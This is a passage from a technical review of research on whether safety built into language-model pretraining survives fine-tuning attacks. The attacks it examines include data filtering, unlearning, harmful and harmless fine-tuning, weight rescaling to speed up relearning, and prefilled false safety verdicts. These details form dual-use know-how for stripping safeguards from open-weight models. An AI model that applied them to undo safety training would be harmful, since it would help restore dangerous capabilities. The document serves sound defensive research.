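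An attacker can also avoid retraining by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts. The attack is less worrying when the information is easy to find, because someone who has the right paper can read it without a model's help. The concern is greater for models that search the web and combine many sources.

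The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends filtering as one of the most durable defences available because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". However, a user can still teach the model the capability or look up the information it lacks, so the framework advises developers not to rely on filtering alone.

### Arithmetic contains no virology

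Harmless fine-tuning should not restore missing facts, and in two experiments it restored almost none. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology stayed the same. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training.

Shang and colleagues ran a similar test with GSM8K. They compared a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* with Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model, to which they had applied an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a finished model so that dangerous text produces activations close to a random vector, while its activations on other text stay much the same. They also trained a second copy of Zephyr to imitate the filtered model's predictions on biology text. The table gives cloze accuracy. The last column is calculated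 from the percentages, assuming the test had 1,076 questions.

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered in pretraining | 24.63% | 25.19% | 6 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 28.07% | 36.25% | 88 |
| Zephyr-7B imitating the filtered model | 31.32% | 31.97% | 7 |

Zephyr can't have learned 88 answers about viruses from fine-tuning on school arithmetic, so RMU must have left the knowledge in the weights and blocked the model from using it. Most of the recovery came within the first epoch. The filtered model still scored no better than guessing.

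The comparison isn't entirely fair to unlearning. Zephyr is the more capable model, averaging 56.94% on four tests of general ability even after RMU, against 42.19% for the filtered model, and it presumably had more biology to recover. Comparing the two versions of Zephyr is fairer because they started from the same weights. The imitating version had learned the biology in its original pretraining, yet its score hardly moved. A model can therefore still appear ignorant of biology after arithmetic training even if it learned the biology in pretraining. But the imitating version also began with more correct answers than the RMU version, so it had forgotten less.

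### Why facts take longer to restore than compliance

Fine-tuning can make a post-trained model comply with harmful requests by changing only how it begins its answers, and the same change works for almost every request. The ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals didn't have to contain the answers to the test requests, because the model could already produce those answers.

Facts don't generalise like this. A paper on one virus contains little information about the mutations of another, so an attacker needs data that covers each missing fact, or at least enough to infer it. Loosely speaking, changing a model from refusing everything harmful to answering everything takes one bit of information. Picking the right answer from four equally likely options takes two bits, so answering all 1,076 cloze questions takes up to 2,152 bits, practically none of which are in GSM8K.

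The 10,000 steps can't be meaningfully compared with SafeLM's attack success rates (ASRs), because the *Deep Ignorance* tests measured how many questions the model answered correctly, while the SafeLM tests measured how often it complied with harmful requests. A score of 25% on WMDP-Bio means the model knows nothing useful, but as an ASR it means the model answers a quarter of harmful requests. A filtered model could even have a high ASR and be nearly harmless, if it confidently gave wrong instructions and the judge didn't notice.

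O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as writing insults or trying to comply with a harmful request. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small part of the corpus. A propensity doesn't depend on particular documents, because a model can learn to follow instructions from harmless examples and then follow harmful instructions too. This would also explain why Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest documents raised ASR after fine-tuning.

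To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to attack with prompts that contained examples of compliance. The result supports their distinction, but it comes from one pair of small models. The biology experiment also used different model sizes, training data and tests, in addition to removing a different kind of material.

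### When harmless text implies the harmful answer

Filtering can also fail to remove knowledge if a model can infer the missing facts from the remaining data. Li and colleagues showed this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drug effects in which they controlled every sentence the model saw. Some compounds, alone or in pairs, lead to safe outcomes such as lower blood pressure, and others lead to unsafe ones such as heart failure.

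The text can state each relation in either direction. The researchers counted "Drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless because it is an ordinary side-effect warning. They counted only text like "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it would tell someone who wants to cause heart failure which drug to use. They trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data.

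| Pretraining data | ASR after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 43.20% | 73.46% |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | 53.89% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added (SRP) | 2.20% | 75.00% |

Removing the harmful statements left the warnings in place, and the models learned to turn these into harmful statements. Post-training trained the models to refuse instead, but harmless fine-tuning then weakened the refusals. The 43.20% ASR is thus due to both the knowledge that filtering missed and the weakened refusals. Rewriting the harmful statements as descriptions of dangerous behaviour worked even worse, with an ASR of 62.00%, probably because the rewritten text still linked each drug to its effect.

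The broader filter solved the problem by also removing the warnings, but accuracy on safe questions fell by nearly 20 points. Much of that loss may be unavoidable in such a small world. Questions about dangerous side effects count as safe, and a model can't answer them if the filter has removed every mention of a dangerous outcome.

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist resembles the broader filter because it removes whole documents on a subject, whether they contain warnings or instructions. It barely lowered scores on general tests because dangerous biology is a small part of web text and those tests include few questions about it. Someone who wanted help with virology for a good purpose would notice the loss. MedSafetyWorld is too simple to show how often a large model could infer real weapons knowledge from harmless biology, but the problem may grow with size because larger models have more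 facts to combine and are better at combining them.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, but a token filter can remove just one sentence, such as a sentence on treating an infection in a document about farming. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models this small know too little about real weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference.

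Researchers trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens and tested two ways of filtering them. Loss masking lets the model read the marked tokens but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, and they did not do noticeably worse on subjects outside biology.

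Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown, which is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The slowdown grew with model size, reaching about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal in their largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that predict protein sequences instead of text. These models, which had between 35 million and 3 billion parameters, did worse on viral proteins when the training data contained none, and the gap was wider for larger models.

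The 7,000-fold slowdown describes the model before an attack, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much data. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*.

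Token removal has another advantage if a developer wants the model to refuse questions on the removed subject. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

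### How 300 million tokens became 100,000

The advantage of document filtering over post-hoc methods was thus more than tenfold in one study and only 1.5-fold in another. A later experiment makes the disagreement look even larger. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the forbidden subject and counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. These are their results at about one billion parameters:

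| Method | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.00× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47× |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.16× |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 2.09 million | 20.36× |

By this measure, document filtering lasted through fine-tuning on about a tenth as much text as one epoch of GSM8K. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens as that.

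Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of recovery. Medical papers have their own vocabulary, abbreviations and layout, and a model that picks these up will predict the next token better without knowing more medicine. The unfiltered model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and the filter would have removed a fifth of them, or 4 billion. It seems unlikely that 100,000 tokens could replace the facts in 4 billion, but they could teach a model the style of a medical paper. Questions with right and wrong answers are therefore a better test than loss of whether dangerous knowledge has come back, while loss is more useful for ranking methods tested in the same way.

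Active suppression did far better than filtering alone in that ranking. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents, which changes the weights to make that text less probable. General ability fell only slightly, though biology performance fell somewhat more than under document filtering. The benefit also grew with model size. Recovering the removed knowledge took three times as many tokens as after filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at one billion. With filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about two epochs of GSM8K, and a determined attacker could easily train on that much text.

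Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result. They argue that slow relearning needn't come from missing information, because two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights. The product is 1 whether both weights are 1 or one is 4 and the other is ¼, but a gradient step at the same learning rate changes it about eight times as much in the second case. An attacker can therefore rescale a model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers, to make it learn faster.

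When Rosati and colleagues rescaled the weights of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, it learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model had in the same number of steps. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that safety pretraining may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for the scale of the weights.

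Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They ran 293 updates with three random seeds, a small fraction of the original attack, and trained on test-style questions rather than scientific papers. On questions held out of training, the accelerated filtered model still scored a few points below the unfiltered one, although the difference was within the variation between runs. The main comparison is also between an accelerated filtered model and an unfiltered model in its original form. A real attacker would accelerate either model, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The challenge does show that a step count is specific to a particular attack on a particular set of weights, and that a cleverer attack may need fewer steps.

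### A fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss-120b

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tried a much stronger attack on a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters. Before releasing the model's weights, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. The company had already reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the earlier GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

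The researchers assumed an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, but the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

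The filtering does not explain that outcome. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After removing the refusals from both, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving its biology data had no substantial effect. They suggest that an attacker may not gain much by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology, but that could be because the model had already learned most of it.

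Halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than removing a subject. A fact that appears in a hundred documents will probably still appear in about fifty, and a large model may learn it from only a few. The test also gave the model a web browser, so it could look up facts that the filters had kept out of pretraining. Because OpenAI didn't train an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the filters slowed the attack.

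## How much do the results depend on how the fine-tuning is done?

Small changes in fine-tuning can determine whether a model's safety seems to survive. In one experiment on an ordinary chat model, lowering the learning rate for just the first ten updates cut the final attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%. There is much less evidence of this kind for safety-pretrained models. Maini and colleagues, Shang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all fine-tuned SafeLM, but none report trying several learning rates in these tests or comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and LoRA on their filtered models but averaged the results together.

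### The settings behind each claim

| Experiment | Model size | Fine-tuning data | Epochs and steps | Batch size | Learning rate | Full or LoRA | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, SafeLM | 1.7 billion | GSM8K | "a round" | not stated | not stated | not stated | HarmBench classifier |
| Shang and colleagues, SafeLM | 1.7 billion | GSM8K (7,473 problems), or GSM8K partly replaced by harmful pairs | 1 epoch, 1,869 steps | 4 | 0.00001, cosine decay | not stated | HarmBench classifier, or BeaverTails moderation model for the harmful mixtures |
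| Li and colleagues, SRP and SafeLM | 1.7 billion | GSM8K or 330 harmful pairs, plus about 30 of the model's own examples | several epochs | not stated | not stated | not stated | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Li and colleagues, MedSafetyWorld | 135 million | 5,000 harmless drug questions | 3 epochs, about 235 steps | 64 | 0.001 at its peak | not stated | program that checks for the correct answer |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 1.86 million harmless conversations (728 million tokens) | | | | | choice between two actions |
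| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models | 6.9 billion | 24,453 biology documents (305 million tokens in all) | 2 epochs, about 10,000 steps | 16 | 0.00002 | two runs of each | accuracy on biology questions |

("Not stated" means that the paper leaves the setting out. The comparison of training settings covers only refusals and dangerous knowledge, so those cells are blank for the multiple-choice test of an AI's choices.)

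Each of these results applies only to the settings that produced it. SafeLM's ASR of 0.80% in the newer GSM8K test came after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of four. The original study by Maini and colleagues reports 20.0% in its text and 23.0% in its charts after a single "round" of fine-tuning, which the paper doesn't describe in enough detail to repeat exactly. Shang and colleagues give the most detail, but they don't say whether they used full fine-tuning or LoRA, and their notation for the fine-tuned weights, θ + Δθ, fits both.

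Li and colleagues fully report the size and speed of their attack in MedSafetyWorld, their artificial world of invented drugs, but not of their attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter models. They searched for the best learning rate for instruction tuning, and in MedSafetyWorld they used the same peak rate for the attack as for instruction tuning. If they did the same with the larger models, their attack on SafeLM used a learning rate of 0.0005, 50 times the 0.00001 in the newer GSM8K test.

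The same paper describes the harmless data for MedSafetyWorld in two incompatible ways. According to one appendix, the questions gave a safe outcome and asked which drug caused it. According to another, they gave a pair of drugs and asked for the outcome. If the first description is right, the harmless fine-tuning trained the model to answer questions in the same form as the harmful requests it was supposed to refuse, which also give an outcome and ask for a drug. That would make the high ASR after data filtering less surprising. Li and colleagues also tried a version of the world with longer chains of cause and effect, but found the fine-tuning results too unstable to use.

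### How far the weights can move

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights. Shang and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which updates each weight θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η( m / (√v + ε) + λθ )

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If the recent gradients are similar, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η whatever their size. If positive and negative gradients cancel out, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves.

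With cosine decay, the learning rate falls smoothly from its starting value to nearly zero, so its average is about half the starting value. Over 1,869 steps, a weight could move by about 1,869 × 0.00001 ÷ 2 = 0.0093 if every step moved it in the same direction. If the gradients pointed in random directions, most of the steps would cancel out and the weight would move by about 0.0003.

The same calculation for the biology attack by O'Brien and colleagues gives a maximum movement of about 0.2 at a constant learning rate, or 0.1 with cosine decay, assuming a similar optimiser. That is 11 to 21 times the maximum in the newer SafeLM test, though the learning rate was only twice as high. The MedSafetyWorld attack took only about 235 steps, but its learning rate of 0.001 allows roughly as much movement as the biology attack's 10,000 steps. Step count alone is therefore a poor measure of how severe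 a test was. Equal movement may not do equal damage in models of such different sizes, however, since small models usually train well at higher learning rates.

Batch size matters partly because it determines the number of steps per epoch. An epoch of GSM8K takes 1,869 steps at a batch size of 4 and 117 at a batch size of 64. At the same learning rate, the smaller batch size can move the weights up to 16 times as far, although its noisier gradients cause more of the updates to cancel out.

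These calculations also show how much the severity of the harmful attack on SafeLM depends on its unreported settings. With a batch size of 4, five epochs of the 330 harmful pairs and 30 added examples would take 450 steps. Those steps would allow about a quarter as much movement as Shang and colleagues' GSM8K test if run at the learning rate used there, but about 12 times as much at the rate Li and colleagues used for instruction tuning. SafeLM's ASR was above 75% after the attack. If the attack was mild, SafeLM is very fragile against harmful data. If it was severe, SafeLM might still withstand milder harmful fine-tuning reasonably well, as it seemed to do on the BeaverTails mixtures.

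Using the same learning rate on two models doesn't guarantee an equal test. In the two-weight example from Rosati and colleagues, rescaling the weights from 1 and 1 to 4 and ¼ leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes it learn about eight times as fast under plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, which moves each weight by about the learning rate, the rescaled model still learns (4 + ¼) ÷ (1 + 1), or about 2.1, times as fast. SafeLM and SmolLM2 had very different amounts of pretraining, so the typical sizes of their weights may differ, and the same learning rate may have been a harsher test for one of them.

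### A lower learning rate for ten updates

The drop from 23.4% to 3.8% comes from the Samsum test by Qi, Panda and colleagues. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 1.5% before fine-tuning. The researchers used warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates.

If the learning rate rose in equal steps from a tenth of the full rate to the full rate, the ten warm-up updates added up to 5.5 full-sized ones, so warm-up removed 4.5 updates' worth of movement. Another Samsum run in the same paper lasted more than 600 updates. If this run was as long, warm-up reduced the total possible movement by less than 1%, yet it prevented about 90% of the rise in ASR.

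With the same data and peak learning rate, a researcher would conclude that the model's refusals were durable if they tested it only with warm-up, but not if they tested it without warm-up. The total movement of the weights therefore doesn't fully predict the damage, because a few large updates at the start can matter more than hundreds of later ones.

Warm-up didn't help against harmful data, which push the model towards compliance at every step, so a gentler start only delays the result.

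Shang and colleagues used warm-up when they trained ordinary models to imitate SafeLM, but for the GSM8K fine-tuning they mention only cosine decay. If they used no warm-up, the fine-tuning began at its highest learning rate, which makes SafeLM's low attack success rate more impressive.

That rate was still low, though the fine-tuning was harsh enough to undo some of the safety of ordinary models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the same paper, Shang and colleagues gave two larger base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety post-training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K in the same way. Their average ASR rose from 0.55% to 18.74% and from 0.47% to 16.66%, respectively.

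The results don't show what would happen to SafeLM at a higher learning rate. No model loses its refusals if the rate is low enough, and every model probably does if it is high enough. SafeLM and its baseline can differ only between these extremes, and the size of the gap depends on the rate tested. In the newer GSM8K test, the gap was about 13 points. After the attack with 330 harmful pairs, both models had an ASR above 75%. Tests at increasing learning rates would show whether removing SafeLM's safety takes a higher learning rate than removing an ordinary model's, and how much higher.

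### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA makes only low-rank changes to a model's weights, but these could still disrupt refusals if refusals depend on a few directions in those weights, as *LoX* and Guo and colleagues suggest.

Guo and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) almost levelled off after 100 harmless samples with full fine-tuning, but kept rising with LoRA. A short LoRA test could therefore make a model's refusals look more durable than a longer one would.

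O'Brien and colleagues could have provided another such comparison, because they attacked each model four times with the biology papers, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. However, their graphs show only the mean of the four runs, with a shaded band for the standard deviation. If a model answered 40% of the questions correctly after each full fine-tuning run and 30% after each LoRA run, the graph would show 35%, with a band of five or six points on either side. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the average would overstate the model's durability.

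The LoRA runs may also have been milder attacks. All four runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, but the same rate moves the weights by different amounts under the two methods. In LoRA's correction, (α/r)BA, B starts at zero. With AdamW, the first update changes each entry of B by about η. Each weight in the layer therefore changes by about η times a sum of r entries of A with various signs, multiplied by α/r. To take some illustrative values, if r is 16, α/r is 2 and the entries of A are about 0.01 in size, the change is about

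2 × √16 × 0.01 × η = 0.08η

With full fine-tuning, the change in a weight would be about η. The LoRA updates have more effect as B grows, but they may still have moved the weights less over the whole attack than full fine-tuning did. If so, including the LoRA runs in the average made filtering look more durable than it was under full fine-tuning alone. The comparison between filtering and circuit breaking is less likely to be affected, since O'Brien and colleagues averaged the four runs for every model.

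They also tried mixing Wikipedia text into the biology papers, but this didn't improve the attack. For their harmless test, they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text alone and kept all other settings the same. That test ran for about five times as many steps as an epoch of GSM8K, with four times the batch size and twice the learning rate. The filtered models' stability under harmless training has therefore been tested more thoroughly than SafeLM's, at least in the amount of training and the variety of methods.

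### The text around the question

During safety post-training, a model learns to refuse when a harmful request appears inside a particular chat template. Changing the template can therefore change how often the model refuses, even if its weights stay the same. SRP's host relies on this effect by ending the template with the marker that opens a safety verdict.

The MedSafetyWorld experiments show that the last token before the model's own words can strongly affect whether it complies with a harmful request. Li and colleagues started each answer to a harmful request with either "The" or a false "Safe" verdict. In the version with longer chains of cause and effect, the SRP model complied 0.40% of the time after "The" and 16.80% of the time after the false verdict. For a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training, the rates were 2.20% and 64.20%.

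These attacks used only the prompt, without any prior fine-tuning, so the difference came entirely from how the answer began. A template ending with the same token would have the same effect, because the model would receive identical text. After fine-tuning, a high or low ASR could therefore depend on both the template and any lasting change in the weights.

Tice and colleagues found that their models chose the bad action less often when the system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also asked each question in eight formats and reported how much the results varied. Running a similar check on SafeLM after fine-tuning would show whether it refuses as reliably with an unfamiliar template as with the one it learned.

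### Longer tests of tampering

Earlier research on open-weight models is a reason to be cautious about durability claims based on a single kind of test. A method called TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker to make its safeguards resistant to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations of TAR, by Qi and others (2024) and Che and others (2025). Both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made models less fluent, and damaged unrelated abilities.

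O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because of these findings, its cost and its delicate training process. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had been the most tamper-resistant method in tests by Che and others. Their estimate that filtering lasts over ten times as long is therefore relative only to circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

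To judge how demanding their attack was, they compared it with the attacks in ten earlier papers on models with at least a billion parameters. Theirs used the most distinct examples, the most steps, and the most steps multiplied by batch size. That product is about 160,000 passages, compared with 7,473 problems in an epoch of GSM8K. But none of these measures includes the learning rate, and the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning attacks are difficult to compare. The attack also went through the biology papers twice, so about half of its steps repeated text from the first pass.

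The paper is also inconsistent about how long earlier safeguards last. In the abstract the limit is a few dozen fine-tuning steps, but in the introduction attackers can undo them within several hundred steps or fewer. Both may be true of different safeguards and settings, but the improvement from filtering would look considerably smaller when compared with the second figure.

Testing more settings would take little compute compared with pretraining. Each biology attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues, whose models are the same size, put one pretraining run at about 20,000 GPU-hours. Ten more attacks, at different learning rates and with full fine-tuning and LoRA reported separately, would take about 340 GPU-hours, or less than 2% as much. (The two groups used slightly different GPUs, so the comparison is rough.) For SafeLM the proportion would be far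 smaller, because an epoch of GSM8K has about a three-hundredth as many tokens as the biology attack.

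## Does the durability come from early safety data or from more of it?

No experiment has yet separated the effect of getting safety data early from the effect of getting more of it. Safety-pretrained models are trained on safety data earlier than post-trained models, and on far more of it, so either difference could explain why their safety lasts longer. The closest comparisons suggest that a model can gain some durability against harmless fine-tuning even after ordinary pretraining. Against harmful fine-tuning, models with safety data in their pretraining have been more durable, but they were also trained on much more safety data. All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

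### A thousand times as much safety data

SafeLM was pretrained on more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, while its post-trained baseline learned to refuse from a chat mixture that was only about a tenth refusals. Even if that mixture contained a billion tokens, which is probably a generous estimate, only about 100 million of them would be refusals, or about a thousandth of the tokens in the rewritten pages.

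The answer greatly affects how much compute a developer needs. If safety data has to come early, the developer must pretrain a new model from scratch. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, each run took 32 GPUs for six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. If the amount is what matters, the developer could continue training a finished model on safety data.

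Existing explanations of fragility differ on whether the amount or the timing of safety data matters more. Elasticity is a theory about amount, because its formula weights each dataset by size and has no term for the order of training. *LoX* also favours amount, since more alignment data after pretraining made safety last longer. Maini and colleagues lean towards timing, arguing that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that later training can hide harmful behaviour learned in pretraining but can't remove it.

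A clean test would train several models on the same safety text, with the same number of tokens, and vary only the point in training at which that text appears. None of the comparisons below fully does this.

### Feedback from the first token

The oldest of them comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). They wanted models to avoid three kinds of text: offensive comments, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. For each, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the pretraining data. The models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

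Their most successful method was conditional training, which puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other segment. The model learns to predict the text and the markers in the usual way. Users then start the model's output with the "good" marker, and it continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training. SafeLM's harmfulness tags and SRP's verdicts are later versions of the same idea, though SRP places its label after the text.

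Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the scores:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | keeps it, after a "bad" marker | best balance of good behaviour and ability |
| Filtering | drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | strong, but reduced ability most on two of the three tasks |
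| Unlikelihood training | makes its tokens less probable | large gain on offensive text, small gains elsewhere |
| Reward-weighted regression | gives it less weight in the loss | slight gain, with a loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | gives it less weight if it scores worse than the model expected | slight gain, with a loss of ability |

In unlikelihood training, each token in a bad segment adds log(1 − p) to the quantity being maximised, where p is the model's probability for that token. A bad token adds −2.30 if its probability is 0.9 but only −0.01 if its probability is 0.01, so training pushes the probability down.

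Reward-weighted regression instead multiplies a segment's ordinary log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β sets how much the score matters. For offensive text, R runs from 0 (harmless) to −1 (certainly offensive). With β = 1, the most offensive sentence would count 37% as much as a harmless one, so the model would still learn to write it. Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/β), where V is the model's own estimate of the score.

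With conditional training, the average probability that a sample was offensive fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To test whether feedback had to come from the start, the researchers took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their pretraining and used the scores only for the remaining tokens. These runs saw the same documents in the same order as the originals.

The model with feedback throughout produced about 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the model with feedback for the second half and 2.3 for the model with feedback for the last tenth. (The paper gives that last tenth as 3.3 billion tokens, but its set-up implies about 330 million.) The model with feedback throughout also resisted hostile prompts better. Another language model wrote these prompts and improved them over ten rounds, and it needed all ten to get as much personal information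 from this model as it got in one round from a model with late feedback.

This design keeps the text constant but not the amount of feedback. A model that gets feedback from the start of training gets twice as much as one that starts halfway and ten times as much as one that starts at 90%. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They add that even a tenth of the training budget is far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning, so ordinary post-training would presumably do worse than either of their late versions.

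Their main experiments don't measure durability. The researchers did no harmful fine-tuning, and they fine-tuned the pretrained models only on GLUE, a set of text-classification tasks, after which they measured accuracy but not offensive output. The study is good evidence that more feedback, starting earlier, makes a small model better behaved when pretraining ends, but later work would have to test whether the improvement survives further training.

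### Harmfulness tags in pretraining or only in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues ran a closer test of this, comparing SafeLM, which saw harmfulness tags in pretraining, with an ordinary model that first saw them during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 8% for SafeLM and about 30% for the other model. They take this to confirm that safety must be part of pretraining.

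The 22-point gap is too large to credit to the timing of the tags alone. The 8% matches SafeLM's result with SafeBeam and all of its safety data, whereas the model with late tags had "standard pretraining", which seems to mean none of that data. Without SafeBeam, the safety data alone lowered ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 38.8% to 20.0% (in the paper's text) or 23.0% (in its charts), so much of the gap may come from the data rather than the tags.

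A rough correction is to compare how much tags and SafeBeam improved each kind of model. In the model that learned tags in pretraining, SafeBeam lowered ASR from 20.0% to 8.3%, a reduction of nearly 60% (or about 64%, starting from the charts' 23.0%). If the model with late tags was otherwise the same as the ordinary one and also used SafeBeam, its ASR fell from 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of 23%. Tags therefore seem to work better when the model learns them in pretraining.

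But SafeLM, the model with early tags, was also trained on many more of them. Its pretraining data had tags throughout every unsafe passage, and it then went through the same tagged instruction tuning as the other model, in which the researchers added tags to only a tenth of the responses from one dataset. A better comparison would be an ordinary model trained on billions of tokens of tagged web text after pretraining.

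### Verdicts learned late

The comparison by Li and colleagues is better controlled. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with SRP's safety verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another with verdicts only in post-training. They used the same underlying text for both models and the same peak learning rate in both stages, so the late verdicts weren't at a disadvantage from an unusually low learning rate.

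Before any fine-tuning, late verdicts provided most of the protection against prompt attacks. The table shows how often a judge found that each model complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | No verdicts | Verdicts only in post-training | Verdicts in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 characters of a harmful answer supplied | 64.24% | 17.68% | 7.47% |
| Optimised string added to the request, DirectHarm4 | 21.19% | 4.89% | 2.89% |
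| Optimised string added to the request, AdvBench | 35.70% | 7.41% | 1.56% |

Post-training alone achieved 82% to 89% of the total improvement on each attack, and adding verdicts to pretraining achieved the rest. The model with early verdicts did better partly because it caught more unsafe responses (91.2%, compared with 80.4% for the model without them), although it also mistakenly flagged slightly more safe ones.

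Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so late verdicts were enough for harmless data, at least on a hosted service that adds its own examples and controls the template. As training on harmful data continued, the model with late verdicts quickly lost its protection, while the ASR of the model with early verdicts stayed low.

It is unclear what the model with late verdicts lost. If the host's template was in use, the model couldn't simply skip its verdict on the request. It must have either written something else after the opening marker or started calling harmful requests safe. A model that judged requests less accurately would be more likely to call harmful ones safe, which fits this model's lower score before the attack.

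This is the strongest evidence that verdicts in pretraining add durability against harmful data, but the amount of practice again differed greatly. At one verdict per 100-word segment, or about 130 tokens, 100 billion tokens of pretraining text would contain about 770 million verdicts. Li and colleagues also randomly discarded half of their post-training data because they worried that heavy post-training would obscure the effects of pretraining. That is reasonable for showing that pretraining matters, but it makes late verdicts less likely to add as much durability as early ones.

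Li and colleagues attribute the durability to coverage, since pretraining text shows the model verdicts in a much wider range of contexts than chat data does. Wide coverage doesn't have to come early. They even suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, because the model with late verdicts caught up quickly in judging safety as model size increased. They didn't test this suggestion, and their comparisons of model sizes didn't include fine-tuning attacks.

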